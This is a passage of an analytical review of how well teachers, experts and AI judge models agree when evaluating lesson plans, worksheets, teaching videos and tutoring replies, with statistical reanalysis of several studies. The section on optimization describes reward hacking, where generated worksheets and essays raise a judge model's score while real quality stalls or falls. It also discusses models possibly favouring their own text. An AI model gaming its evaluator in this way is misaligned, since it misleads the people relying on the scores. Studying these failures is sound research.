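Teachers judged lessons for the grades they knew, so splitting the results by school level also splits them by group of teachers. The win rates of the human plans, over all four criteria, were:

| School level | Pairs against GPT-4 | Win rate | Pairs against LLaMA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 120 | 61.5% | 87 | 64.9% |
| Middle | 28 | 45.5% | 38 | 49.3% |
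| High | 58 | about 59% | 65 | 40.8% |
| All | 206 | 58.7% | 190 | 53.6% |

(The figure of about 59% follows from the others in its column.)

The pooled result against LLaMA was close to a tie, at 53.6%, but the two larger groups had opposite preferences. Elementary teachers chose the human plan almost two times in three, while high-school teachers chose LLaMA's plan about three times in five. The pooled figure therefore depends on how many pairs each group judged. It would be about 51% if the numbers of elementary and high-school pairs were swapped and each group's preferences stayed the same.

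Only separate win rates for each group show that the groups want different things. An agreement figure would hardly have revealed this split. Suppose two teachers from the same school level had voted on every pair, and the only systematic differences in support were those between levels. The formula that links agreement to the win rate then gives 52.6% agreement, compared with 50.3% expected by chance, and a kappa of 0.05. A reader would probably take that for random disagreement.

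The reversal between elementary and high school is unlikely to come from the choice of lessons alone. The gap is 24 points, with a margin of about 16 points if the four votes on each pair are counted as one. The high-school result is weaker on its own, because LLaMA's 59.2% has a margin of 12 points, which includes an even split. Both margins also ignore the small number of teachers. Sixteen people covered three school levels, so one or two with strong tastes could have moved a group's win rate a lot. No group judged another group's lessons, so the split could reflect different tastes among high-school teachers or better high-school plans from LLaMA.

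Sarkar and colleagues conclude that models become more competitive at higher grades. LLaMA's results fit that conclusion, but GPT-4 did about as badly against the human plans in high school as in elementary school. In high school, LLaMA beat the human plans, the human plans beat GPT-4, and GPT-4 beat LLaMA in 54.6% of choices. No set of Bradley–Terry strengths could reproduce this cycle, but it may be due to chance, since each match-up had only 38 to 65 pairs.

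### One teacher per pair

Sarkar and colleagues don't report a measure of agreement between teachers, and probably couldn't have calculated one. They describe the 529 pairs as unique, which suggests that only one teacher judged each pair. This is uncertain, because sixteen teachers judging the planned 20 pairs each would have covered only 320. If "unique" refers to each combination of teacher and pair, more than one teacher may have judged some pairs.

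Using one teacher per pair estimates a win rate efficiently, but it cannot distinguish the disputed and unanimous cases described earlier. Having a second teacher judge even 50 of the pairs would have shown roughly which case was closer to the truth.

Related work gives some reason to expect low agreement. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had 20 secondary teachers score learning activities from three AI systems on a published rubric, and found an overall Fleiss' kappa of −0.02. But the sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so each teacher could have seen only a few of the 30 activities. The kappa may therefore measure disagreement about the three systems rather than about particular activities.

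### Asking GPT-3.5 what students would learn

Teachers' time limits how many lesson plans or worksheets a study can compare. He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill (2024), in *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments*, tried to get around this with GPT-3.5, which was already a cheap, older model at the time. They first asked models to play students, but the models learned implausibly fast. GPT-4, in the role of a novice, solved about 40% of a quiz on systems of equations after reading six sentences of a video transcript. So they asked GPT-3.5 to act as an expert who predicts test results:

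1. The prompt describes a student by two skill levels from 1 to 5, one for setting up equations from a word problem and one for solving them.
2. It then shows the teaching material and a test question.
3. GPT-3.5 estimates the probability that the student will answer correctly.
4. The average over all test questions is the predicted score.

To check these predictions, He-Yueya and colleagues tried to reproduce two known effects. The expertise reversal effect is that beginners learn more from worked examples (problems with step-by-step solutions) than from solving problems unaided, but this advantage disappears or reverses for more advanced students. In the experiment they imitated, with 42 Year 9 students in Sydney, worked examples helped the weaker students and made no significant difference to the stronger ones. The variability effect is that students learn more from varied problems than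 from nearly identical ones, if they have enough working memory to spare. Among 60 students at a technical school, variety helped those who received worked solutions but not those who had to solve the problems themselves.

GPT-3.5's predictions for 120 invented students showed both patterns. He-Yueya and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training data probably included descriptions of the original experiments, but they used new problems from a different area of mathematics and never named the effects in the prompts.

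It was still a fairly easy test. Whether a worksheet includes solutions is obvious at a glance, so success is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 could rank two worksheets of the same kind. No real students used the new materials, so the researchers could check only the direction of the effects, not their size. The statistical tests are also weaker than they look. Two skill levels, each from 1 to 5, allow only 25 different students, and the researchers set GPT-3.5 to give nearly the same output every time, so most of the 120 predictions added little new information.

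### Worksheets written for a judge

He-Yueya and colleagues then used GPT-3.5's predictions as a reward. They started with a very poor worksheet, a single worked example that only required adding two numbers. Its predicted score was 20. In each of 19 rounds, GPT-4 was given up to eight of the best worksheets so far, with their scores, and wrote three new ones for a student at the lowest level in both skills. GPT-3.5 then scored the new worksheets. Predicted scores rose and then levelled off.

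To test whether the worksheets had improved, the researchers recruited 95 people with teaching experience. The raters compared the starting worksheet and nine random ones from the optimization, two at a time, moving a slider towards the one they thought would help an eighth-grader more on an upcoming test. An attention check removed 41% of the participants, leaving 270 ratings, or about six per pair.

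Across the ten worksheets, the correlation between predicted scores and teachers' preferences was 0.66. With so few worksheets, the 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.91, so the true correlation could be anything from negligible to very strong. Including the starting worksheet probably raised the correlation, since almost anyone would rank it low.

Among worksheets with predicted scores between 60 and 90, teachers sometimes saw no difference between worksheets that GPT-3.5 scored clearly differently. Optimization produces mostly high-scoring worksheets, so the judge was least informative in the range where the method relied on it most. The ratings show only that rising scores stopped matching teachers' preferences, not that teachers liked the later worksheets less.

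The judge, GPT-3.5, seems to have rewarded one worksheet for its hints without checking the sums. The worksheet has a predicted score of 87 and contains three word problems, each with hints that include the equations. None of the problems has a whole-number answer. The zoo would need 6.75 zebras, the magic show would have sold 6⅔ VIP tickets, and the garden would contain 10⅔ tulips. The worksheet printed next to it in the paper scored only 34. That one also has faults, including crows with four legs, but three of its four problems work out.

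*Elementary Math Word Problem Generation using Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar weakness. Its judge models reliably identified incomplete sentences and unsuitable topics, but they agreed poorly with the human annotators on whether a problem was solvable or suited the grade. The annotators agreed closely with one another, so vague criteria probably don't explain the gap. He-Yueya and colleagues only asked their model for a student's chance of passing a test. A current model would very probably detect the fractional zebras if asked to solve the problems.

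### Why agreement can fail under optimization

A better judge would make fewer mistakes, but optimization would still concentrate on the ones that remained. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

$$J = T + B + \epsilon$$

$T$ is the true quality of the text, $B$ is the judge's bias towards features such as length, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Leaving the noise aside, suppose that $T$ has a standard deviation of 10 points across ordinary worksheets and $B$ an independent standard deviation of 5. The correlation between the judge's score and true quality is then

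$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2}} \approx 0.89$$

This looks like an excellent judge. If one worksheet scores 10 points higher than another, it is on average 8 points better, assuming normal distributions.

Now suppose the optimizer has run for a while and all the surviving worksheets are about as good as the model can write. True quality varies by only 2 points, but the bias still varies by 5, because the model can always add another hint or heading. The correlation falls to $2/\sqrt{2^2+5^2} \approx 0.37$, and a 10-point lead now corresponds to a real advantage of only 1.4 points. The judge has the same bias as before, but there is much less real variation left for it to detect.

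Quality can fall as well as stop improving if the features that raise the judge's scores make the text worse. Hints that write out the equations could have this effect, because they spare students a step that the test requires. A check on ordinary worksheets won't reveal the problem if few of them take such hints to an extreme. To learn whether a judge can guide optimization, researchers therefore need people to compare texts from the late rounds, where He-Yueya and colleagues found the judge's ratings diverging from the teachers'.

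### Later evidence

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, observed this kind of divergence with college application essays. The same model revised 23 human-written essays over five rounds and scored each version, while human annotators scored every version on the same rubric. With GPT-3.5, the model's scores rose well above the human ones, and the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and human scores were still improving near the end.

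The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when author and judge had seen the same number of earlier drafts, but not statistically significant when they had not. A fresh copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time, also stayed close to the human scores. This is mildly reassuring about the worksheet study, where the writer and the judge were different models and GPT-3.5 never saw earlier worksheets, but it doesn't rule out biases that a judge has from the start.

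In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) scored a model's lesson plans with a table instead of a judge model. They asked the model to plan five activities for a student and choose options for each one, such as how much support to give. The table gave points for options that suited the student, and the plan's score was the average. After they fine-tuned a model on the highest-scoring choices, the average score on 30 weak cases rose from 0.05 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. But ratings by 31 trained educators fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5, while their ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same.

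The fine-tuned model made the same choices for all five activities in every case because each activity earned points separately and the student's needs counted as fixed. Under those rules, the highest-scoring plan repeats the single best activity five times. More accurate points in the table wouldn't have prevented this, and the same flaw could affect any judge model that scores the parts of a lesson one by one and averages them.

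The ratings may also have fallen partly because educators were reacting to generic prose, since the fine-tuned model copied its descriptions almost word for word from a bank of stock phrases. The paper presents its result as a warning that a valid measure can be unsafe to optimize, but its own measure had no detectable correlation with educators' ratings even before the fine-tuning. That may be because 90% of those first ratings were a 4 or a 5, which left little variation to predict. The study shows that a score can rise while plans get worse, but not that fine-tuning broke a good agreement between the score and educators' ratings.

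Developers still train on such scores. *PEARL* (2026), for example, trains tutors with a judge model that grades whole conversations on accuracy, emotional support and several other qualities, which at least lets the judge notice repetition. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of the field, warns that training a tutor on a measure can raise its score without improving learning, and recommends independent checks and tests with real learners. In an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Brunskill similarly says of the worksheet method that models should not replace teaching expertise or real data on what helps students.

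Another option is to reward a tutor for its effect on a simulated student, an idea that He-Yueya and colleagues gave up. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that prompting alone still simulates students badly, and that training on real conversations gives better but still limited results. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on the records of individual learners. In chess, these simulators matched a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for a prompted GPT-5.4. The researchers then used a simulator to train a chess tutor, and human experts rated its guidance as more accurate and more personal than that of a tutor trained with the prompted GPT-5.4 student. A reward based on real learners' behaviour may therefore be harder to satisfy with superficial improvements, but this comparison covers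 only chess and again relies on experts' ratings, not on whether any player improved.

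## Model judges of school materials checked by curriculum experts

Publishers and curriculum bodies use judge models to check lessons when there are too many for their staff to read. Before relying on such a judge, they need to compare its scores with those of people who know the curriculum. The measured agreement depends heavily on whether and when these experts see the judge's scores. In blind scoring, experts score the lessons without seeing the judge's scores. In endorsement, they read the judge's score and say whether they agree. In assisted scoring, they score blind first and can revise after reading the judge's score.

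### Blind scoring at Oak National Academy

Oak National Academy is a publicly funded body in England that publishes free lessons and offers an AI lesson planner called Aila. *Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2024) describes the judge model that Oak built on GPT-4o to check Aila's lessons against 24 criteria, from gender bias to whether quizzes get harder as they go on. Aila kept scoring badly on whether the wrong options in a multiple-choice question are close enough to the right one to challenge students, and the researchers tested the judge on this criterion.

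Twenty teachers employed by Oak scored questions from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasons. The researchers had assigned questions without separating primary from secondary expertise, so they dropped one teacher's scores. That left 311 questions, each scored by a single teacher. The model judge scored each question ten times, and the researchers averaged its scores.

The judge was much stricter than the teachers. One question was about the type of government France had immediately after the Revolution. The right answer was a constitutional monarchy, and the other options were a democratic republic, an absolute monarchy and a socialist state. The teacher gave this a 4, objecting only that students might not know about socialism. The judge gave it 1.5 on average, on the grounds that the options were fundamentally different political systems. The disagreement was partly over the criterion, which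 was whether the answers were "minimally different". The judge applied this literally, while the teacher considered whether a student might plausibly choose a wrong option.

The researchers then sorted the teachers' reasons into themes. Teachers marked a question down if, for example, only the right answer was positive in tone, or only the right answer repeated a word from the question. The revised prompt explained these faults and included eleven example questions with scores and reasons. With this prompt, the judge's average for the French question rose to 3.7, and its results on the full set changed as follows:

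| | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Same score as the teacher | 19% | 27% |
| Within one point | 50% | 61% |
| Judge scored lower | 75% | 62% |
| Judge scored higher | 6% | 11% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Mean squared error | 3.83 | 2.95 |

Clark, Henkel and colleagues, in *Improving Quality and Safety in AI-Generated Lessons*, report almost the same figures for the same exercise.

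Most of this improvement came from the judge becoming more lenient. The mean squared error is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{MSE} = (\text{average difference})^2 + \text{variance of the differences}$$

The published precision and recall for each score imply roughly how often the teachers and the judge gave it. The teachers' average was about 3.0, the original judge's 1.6 and the revised judge's 2.1. The first part of the error, which comes from the gap between these averages, therefore fell from about 2.1 to 1.0, while the second rose slightly, from 1.8 to 2.0. Adding 1.5 points to all the original scores would have reduced the error more than the new prompt did. Even a rule that gave every question a 3 would have had an error of only about 1.7, though it would be useless for telling good questions from bad ones. The revised judge did get somewhat better at telling them apart, since its correlation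 with the teachers' scores rose from about 0.32 to 0.41.

Even that gain may not carry over to new questions. Clark and colleagues used the teachers' comments on the 311 questions to write the second prompt, then compared the two prompts on those same questions. At least ten of the second prompt's eleven examples appear to come from the teachers' ratings, so the prompt probably gave the judge the right score for a few test questions. Eleven examples can't explain all 25 additional exact matches, but the researchers report no test on new questions.

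Only one teacher rated each question, so it is also unclear whether a kappa of 0.32 is close to the maximum achievable or far below it. Clark and colleagues say they lacked the time to get several ratings for each question.

They also argue that a judge that errs on the strict side is preferable because it is more likely to flag problems. But the revised judge still gave about half of the quiz questions a 1, and teachers agreed with only 22% of those scores. It also missed 22% of the questions that teachers had scored 1, the same share as before the revision. If Oak's staff reviewed every question the judge scored 1, they would check about half of the questions and still miss about a fifth of the worst ones.

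### Endorsement of scores for science units

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, a different paper from Soumik's study of the same name, used endorsement. They chose twelve American science units from programmes already recognized for their quality. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each assessed the units on nine criteria from a published rubric, giving a score from 0 to 3, the reasoning behind it and a suggestion for improvement. Two science education experts then marked whether they agreed with each of these. (The paper counts 648 model outputs, but twelve units, three models and nine criteria make 324. The larger number fits the judgments of two experts.)

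| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score given | 2.81 | 2.18 | 2.96 | 2.66 |
| Experts agreed with the score | 84.3% | 37.0% | 87.1% | 69.6% |
| Experts agreed with the reasoning | 84.7% | 81.6% | 92.1% | 86.1% |
| Experts agreed with the suggestion | 77.2% | 81.3% | 88.9% | 82.5% |

The experts agreed more often with the more generous models, which is unsurprising because all twelve units were good. Gemini's average of 2.96 means that it gave less than full marks at most about one time in twenty, so always giving a 3 would have done about as well. Claude gave the same score as Gemini in only 34 of 108 cases, or 31%, which is close to the 37% of its scores that the experts accepted. The experts probably agreed with Claude mainly when it gave a 3. The study shows that Claude was too strict for these experts, but it can't show whether Gemini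 would recognize a bad unit, because it included none.

The experts accepted Claude's reasoning far more often than its scores, perhaps because the same reasoning can support several scores. For example, an expert can agree that students build and revise a model but disagree about whether that deserves a 1 or a 3.

The experts' agreement with the models' scores also varied by topic, from about 65% in Earth science to 71% in life science and 72% in physical science. The models appear to do best in physical science, but the two experts agreed with each other least there, with a kappa of 0.29, compared with 0.47 in life science and 0.49 in Earth science. If these kappas refer to the scores, the experts gave the same yes or no about 71% of the time in physical science and 77% to 78% in the other two topics.

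In one physical science lesson, third-grade students build sculptures that balance on a point. One expert thought the lesson deserved a 3, because students predict, test and revise. The other thought it deserved a 1, because students aren't explicitly asked to use ideas such as force, so the lesson could turn into arts and crafts. The experts disagree about what counts as science teaching, and a better judge model couldn't satisfy both. If a model gives this lesson a 3, the endorsement data contain one yes and one no, and they would be the same if the second expert had preferred a 2.

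### Why endorsement is a weaker test than blind scoring

An expert who would have given a 4 may well endorse a 3 as reasonable. If Oak's teachers had endorsed every score within one point of their own, agreement with the revised judge would have been 61% instead of 27%, even with the same judge and the same teacher opinions.

Seeing a score can also change the expert's opinion, an effect known as anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers tagged quotes from community discussions with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. The majority verdict included 40% of GPT-4's tags among workers who had not seen them, and 81% to 87% among workers who had.

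In the same experiment, GPT-4 scored higher when researchers used such verdicts to evaluate it. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) was 0.47 against the blind tags and 0.79 against tags from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's tags were the same in both cases, so the whole gain came from differences in the people's tags. Schroeder and colleagues caution that experts may be harder to influence than crowdworkers, and tagging themes isn't the same as scoring lessons. Still, the effect is so large that even a much weaker version would seriously inflate an endorsement figure.

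Teachers may also anchor on a suggested mark. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which answers were correct, so teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in some cases and 2 in others. When the fair mark was 8, teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 if it was labelled as an AI's. The suggested mark was off by 3 points, so teachers corrected only about half of the error. When the fair mark was 2, the label made no significant difference. But every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment can't separate anchoring from errors teachers would have made anyway.

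Endorsement can also make disagreeing more work than agreeing. *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that detect industrial faults, reports 93.8% agreement. Its researchers considered blind scoring but found it too laborious for their experts, so they showed five experts the judge's score and explanation and asked for a "y" or an "n", with reasons only for an "n". In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this kind of extra work on 2,784 people who checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct each error they flagged.

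Deferring to a model is sometimes the right decision. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* (Lopes, Kubrusly and colleagues, 2026), four medical educators classified exam questions by the kind of thinking they required, with help from a model that had been 95% accurate in an earlier test. When they overrode the model, they were right only 29.4% of the time. With only four educators, this is weak evidence, but it fits the common-sense view that following a good judge improves people's answers. Answers reached that way are still not an independent check on the judge.

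### Assisted scoring of teaching videos

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) collected blind and assisted scores from the same people to see what changed. EduPanel is a judge for teaching videos whose scores depend on the intended learner. For a video on cell division, the learner might be a seventh-grader who knows that living things are made of cells but not what a chromosome looks like. One instance of Gemini 3 Flash watches the video and lists its content and possible errors. A second uses that list to score factual accuracy and topic coverage. A third watches the video in the role of the learner and scores everything else.

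Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, scored twelve videos on ten criteria from 1 to 5. They first scored the videos without seeing EduPanel's scores or reasons. They then saw both, rated how much they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores.

To measure reliability without EduPanel's influence, the researchers compared its scores with the average of the experts' blind scores, leaving out the highest and lowest for each item. EduPanel was off by 0.85 points on average and the median expert by 0.87. This comparison slightly favours the experts, whose own scores helped form the average. But matching the median expert is a modest achievement, because the experts' blind scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.38. If 0.38 is treated as the reliability of one expert, the average of all twelve has a reliability of about 0.88. A panel of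 several experts would therefore be a much better judge than EduPanel or a typical expert alone.

The paper also compares EduPanel with final scores that one researcher set after reading the blind scores, the experts' discussion and EduPanel's own comments. Against these, EduPanel's error was only 0.55. On the items where the comparison was possible, the experts' blind scores were further from the researcher's scores (0.87) than from the blind average (0.78). EduPanel's comments may have led the researcher to correct conclusions, but because the researcher read them before setting the scores, the 0.55 is not an independent measure of EduPanel's accuracy. Dong and colleagues rightly treat the 0.85 as the main result.

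In at least one case, EduPanel was right and all the experts were wrong. A video on meiosis placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, but it happens earlier, before the cell starts to divide. EduPanel noticed the mistake. All twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. This case shows why a judge that makes different mistakes from people can be more useful than one that merely agrees with them. The researchers found 16 cases where the final score moved clearly away from the experts' average towards EduPanel's. They call 16 an upper limit, since some may be ordinary differences of opinion.

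To find out when experts wrongly trusted the judge, the researchers replaced some of its scores with false ones that differed by at least two points. They kept only the 26 errors that experts could verify from the video. Experts agreed less with these false scores (2.7 out of 5 on average) than with scores that were about right (3.9). But they rejected a false score, by rating their agreement 1 or 2, only 44% of the time. They rejected 51% of the scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low. Even when the false score was four points off, they rejected it only 55% of the time. They also rejected 10% of the scores that were about right.

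The conditions favoured catching errors, since the instructions warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its scores. The experts rarely changed their scores on any item, which limited the damage. On items with a false score, they revised 21% of their scores. The paper reports that 17% of "revised ratings" moved towards the false score, but it is unclear whether this means 17% of the changed scores or 17% of all second-round scores. If it means all second-round scores, about four in five changes were towards the false score.

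After the experts saw EduPanel's real scores, their average error on those items fell from 0.87 to 0.73. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against references that EduPanel hadn't influenced. Practice could explain some or all of the improvement, because no control group scored the videos a second time without help. The experts' alpha also rose from 0.38 to 0.50, which Dong and colleagues see as independent evidence that EduPanel helps experts judge more consistently. The experts did become more consistent, but people who all read the same suggestion will agree more whether or not it is correct.

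### Which criteria people and judges agree on

Model judges seem to be most accurate when they only have to check whether something is present. Some of EduPanel's most accurate scores were for topic coverage, examples, and prompts that ask the learner to produce something. On topic coverage, its published averages imply an error of at most about 0.5 points against the researcher's final scores. He and colleagues could have tested this pattern on nine more criteria, but they don't report agreement for each one.

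Model judges fail most clearly at rating difficulty. Oak's judge reached a kappa of only 0.32 on a criterion about how challenging the wrong answers were, even after the researchers had tuned it on the same questions. *When AI Evaluates Its Own Work* (2025), a study of AI-generated physics problems, also found that an expert and judge models agreed least on the two criteria for difficulty. The expert usually couldn't tell from a student's request how hard a problem the student expected. The judge could also have answered "N/A", but it usually assumed that the student wanted an easy one.

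Describing the student to model judges helps, although they may overreact to the description. When Dong and colleagues changed the intended learner from a middle-school student to a first-year university student, EduPanel's scores for suitable vocabulary rose by an average of 1.43 points, while human raters' scores rose by 0.57.

The evidence is mixed on how well model judges assess accuracy. In the physics study, they came close to the expert on whether a solution was correct. But factual accuracy was one of EduPanel's weakest criteria. Its scores were 0.83 points too high on average, and those from a version built on a GPT model were 0.66 too high. Videos may be harder to judge because a mistake can be in a diagram as well as in the narration. The reference scores are also less certain when the experts don't know the subject well, as with meiosis. But people can settle a dispute about accuracy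 by looking up the answer, which they can't do for difficulty.

None of these studies measured engagement directly. In the tutoring study described earlier, agreement between teachers on engagement had a kappa of only 0.14. EduPanel's closest criterion is perhaps whether the pacing suits the learner, and its error there was 0.17 points. But when the researchers changed the learner, its pacing score moved in the expected direction for only 15 of 32 videos, so the low error doesn't show that EduPanel was judging the pace for the particular learner.

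## Replies to pupils' mistakes scored by tutors and by models

A judge model often agrees with the majority or average verdict of several people more closely than those people agree with one another. This can mean that the model is a better judge than a typical person, but part of the difference arises because averaging reduces the noise in individual verdicts. Two 2026 studies of tutoring on students' mathematical mistakes show both effects.

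### Expert replies and GPT-4o replies

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compares replies by experts, novices and GPT-4o to real students' mistakes. The mistakes came from Bridge, a dataset of 700 excerpts from mathematics tutoring with first- to fifth-graders. In one excerpt, a student is asked how many cookies Mike has left after eating three of his four, and answers ten. The original tutor, a novice, called this a good try and awarded a point. The creators of Bridge asked an expert for a better reply, and the expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

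GPT-4o replied to 122 of these mistakes, with and without written guidance on how to respond. It then scored its own replies and the experts' from 0 to 10 on usefulness, caring and sounding human. A useful reply had to help students correct themselves, not hand them the answer. The table shows how far GPT-4o's average scores were from the experts':

| GPT-4o's guidance | Difference from the experts' replies |
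|---|---|
| Extracted by GPT-4o from 320 tutoring excerpts | +0.68 |
| The same, limited to three steps | +0.58 |
| Developed from interviews with four expert tutors | +0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o without any excerpts | +0.39 |
| None | −0.04 |

The last three figures follow from other comparisons in the paper. The first two differences are statistically significant. Without guidance, GPT-4o was about level with the expert tutors, so the study doesn't show that it beats them by default.

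The paper's title refers to the gap of 0.25 points between the first and third rows. GPT-4o replied better with guidance extracted from experts' behaviour than with guidance based on what experts said in interviews. Most of that gap came from caring, which differed by 0.45 points. Usefulness differed by 0.17 points, which was not statistically significant. The extracted guidance is to begin by acknowledging the student's effort and to end with encouragement. In the interview-based guidance, encouragement is one of many options.

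Novices benefited similarly. Cho and colleagues recruited 500 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, asked them to reply to the same kinds of mistakes, and kept 456 of them in the analysis. Without guidance, their replies scored 0.84 points below the experts' on the average of usefulness and caring. With the extracted guidance, their replies scored about the same as the experts', although the 95% interval runs from 0.61 points below to 0.78 above. Again, the extracted guidance's clear advantage over the interview-based guidance was in caring. About 60% of these replies opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try".

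Earlier human ratings suggest why guidance of this kind helps. Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, had four trained annotators label replies to pupils' mistakes from Bridge and MathDial. The annotators found 92% of expert replies encouraging, compared with 37.5% of GPT-4's and at most 55% of those from each of the six other models. GPT-4 gave away the answer in 47% of its replies, and the experts did so in 9%. An instruction to praise the student's effort and ask questions addresses both the lack of encouragement and the giving away of answers.

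### What the tutors' scores confirm

To check GPT-4o's scoring, Cho and colleagues recruited eight mathematics tutors with an average of 35 months' experience. Four were undergraduates and four were PhD students. They scored 40 replies without knowing who had written them, and six tutors scored each reply. Spearman's rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the tutors' average was 0.707 overall, 0.787 for caring, 0.541 for usefulness and 0.533 for sounding human.

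The published reliability of the tutors' overall scores is 0.81 for one set of 20 replies and 0.77 for the other. Both figures describe the average of six tutors. The formula given earlier for the reliability of an average, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, can be reversed to find the reliability of one tutor:

$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{\text{ICC}_k}{k - (k-1)\,\text{ICC}_k} = \frac{0.81}{6 - 5 \times 0.81} = \frac{0.81}{1.95} \approx 0.415$$

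The result for the other set is 0.36. So about 60% of the variation in one tutor's scores comes from the tutor's strictness or personal taste, or from noise, not from differences between the replies.

These figures also give GPT-4o's correlations a benchmark. If one tutor has a reliability of $r$ and the average of six has a reliability of $R$, another tutor of the same quality should correlate with that average at about $\sqrt{rR}$. A perfect judge would reach about $\sqrt{R}$, the limit already described for the tutoring conversations. The table uses the mean reliability of the two sets and ordinary (Pearson) correlations, to which these formulas apply:

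| Criterion | One more tutor (expected) | GPT-4o (observed) | Perfect judge (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Caring | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Sounding human | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o did almost as well as any judge could on caring, but only about as well as one more tutor on usefulness. The tutors agreed most on usefulness and shared a fairly stable opinion about which replies were useful, but GPT-4o's scores reflected much less of that shared opinion than they did on caring.

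With only 40 replies, the estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for the usefulness correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.8. Differences in strictness between tutors lower the reliabilities but don't affect a correlation, so the expected values for people are probably a little low. Cho and colleagues also averaged GPT-4o's scores over ten runs, which removed some of the noise, while each tutor scored a reply only once.

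Still, the pattern matters for the main result because caring has the same weight as usefulness in the overall score and contributed most to the extracted guidance's advantage over the interview-based guidance. The overall correlation of 0.707 therefore overstates how well GPT-4o identifies which reply would help a student more.

### One model as writer and judge

GPT-4o extracted the guidance, wrote the replies and scored them, so self-preference could have raised the scores of its own replies. This mainly affects the comparison with the experts. GPT-4o wrote both the guided and the unguided replies, so a simple preference for its own text would raise both sets of scores equally. The 0.72-point gain from the extracted guidance is therefore more trustworthy than the 0.68-point lead over the experts.

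In the first of two checks, Cho and colleagues had xAI's Grok 4 Fast score the same replies again. The two leading versions of GPT-4o still beat the experts by a statistically significant margin, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o recognizing its own writing, though it could depend on a preference that Grok and GPT-4o share.

Second, they repeated the whole study with Claude Haiku 4.5 and then with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models scored their guided replies above the experts'. This is weaker evidence about self-preference, because each model was again scoring its own text. A third run is more informative, because the older Claude 3 Haiku scored the experts' replies higher than all the replies it had written with its own guidance. So a model doesn't always score its own text highest in this test, although it could still have a smaller bias.

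Comparing GPT-4o's scores with the tutors' would test more directly whether GPT-4o favours its own text, because the 40 replies included some by experts and some by GPT-4o. If it does, its scores should exceed the tutors' by more on its own replies than on the experts'. Cho and colleagues don't report this comparison or how the tutors scored the experts' replies. The sample would probably have been too small anyway, since 40 replies divided among seven kinds of author or guidance leave about six of each.

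### Judges and annotators in MisconceptDialogue

*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between agreement with individuals and with a majority. GPT-5-mini played a student with a misconception, such as applying the usual rule for multiplying square roots to negative numbers. One of five small open-weight models tutored this student for up to five turns, and the student then tried a new problem. A judge model decided from the answer whether the student now understood the idea.

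Three annotators with a background in mathematics checked 200 of the 2,250 dialogues without seeing the judges' verdicts. Half of the 200 were clean and coherent, and half were of borderline quality.

| | Clean | Borderline |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between two annotators | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Kappa between a judge model and the annotators' majority | 0.79–0.91 | 0.74–0.87 |
| Raw agreement between a judge model and the majority | 95–98% | 90–95% |
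| Dialogues the majority counted as successes | 88% | 75% |

The ranges cover four judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the clean dialogues, the best and worst judges are only three verdicts apart, so the table can't show which one is best.

GPT-5-mini disagreed with the majority on three clean dialogues. In one, the student had learned to integrate by parts but kept choosing the parts in a way that made the integral harder. The judge gave credit for applying the formula correctly, but the annotators saw that the student was still making the original mistake.

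The two kinds of kappa may not be fully comparable. Annotators could answer "Yes", "Partial" or "No", but Lee, Woo and colleagues counted only "Yes" as a success when they compared the majority with the judges. They don't specify whether they did the same for the kappa between annotators. If that kappa uses all three answers, it counts "Partial" from one annotator and "No" from another as a disagreement, while the kappa with the judges treats both answers the same.

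### Why agreement with a majority is higher

Suppose half of the dialogues are real successes and half are failures. Three raters each give the right verdict 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 74.5\%$$

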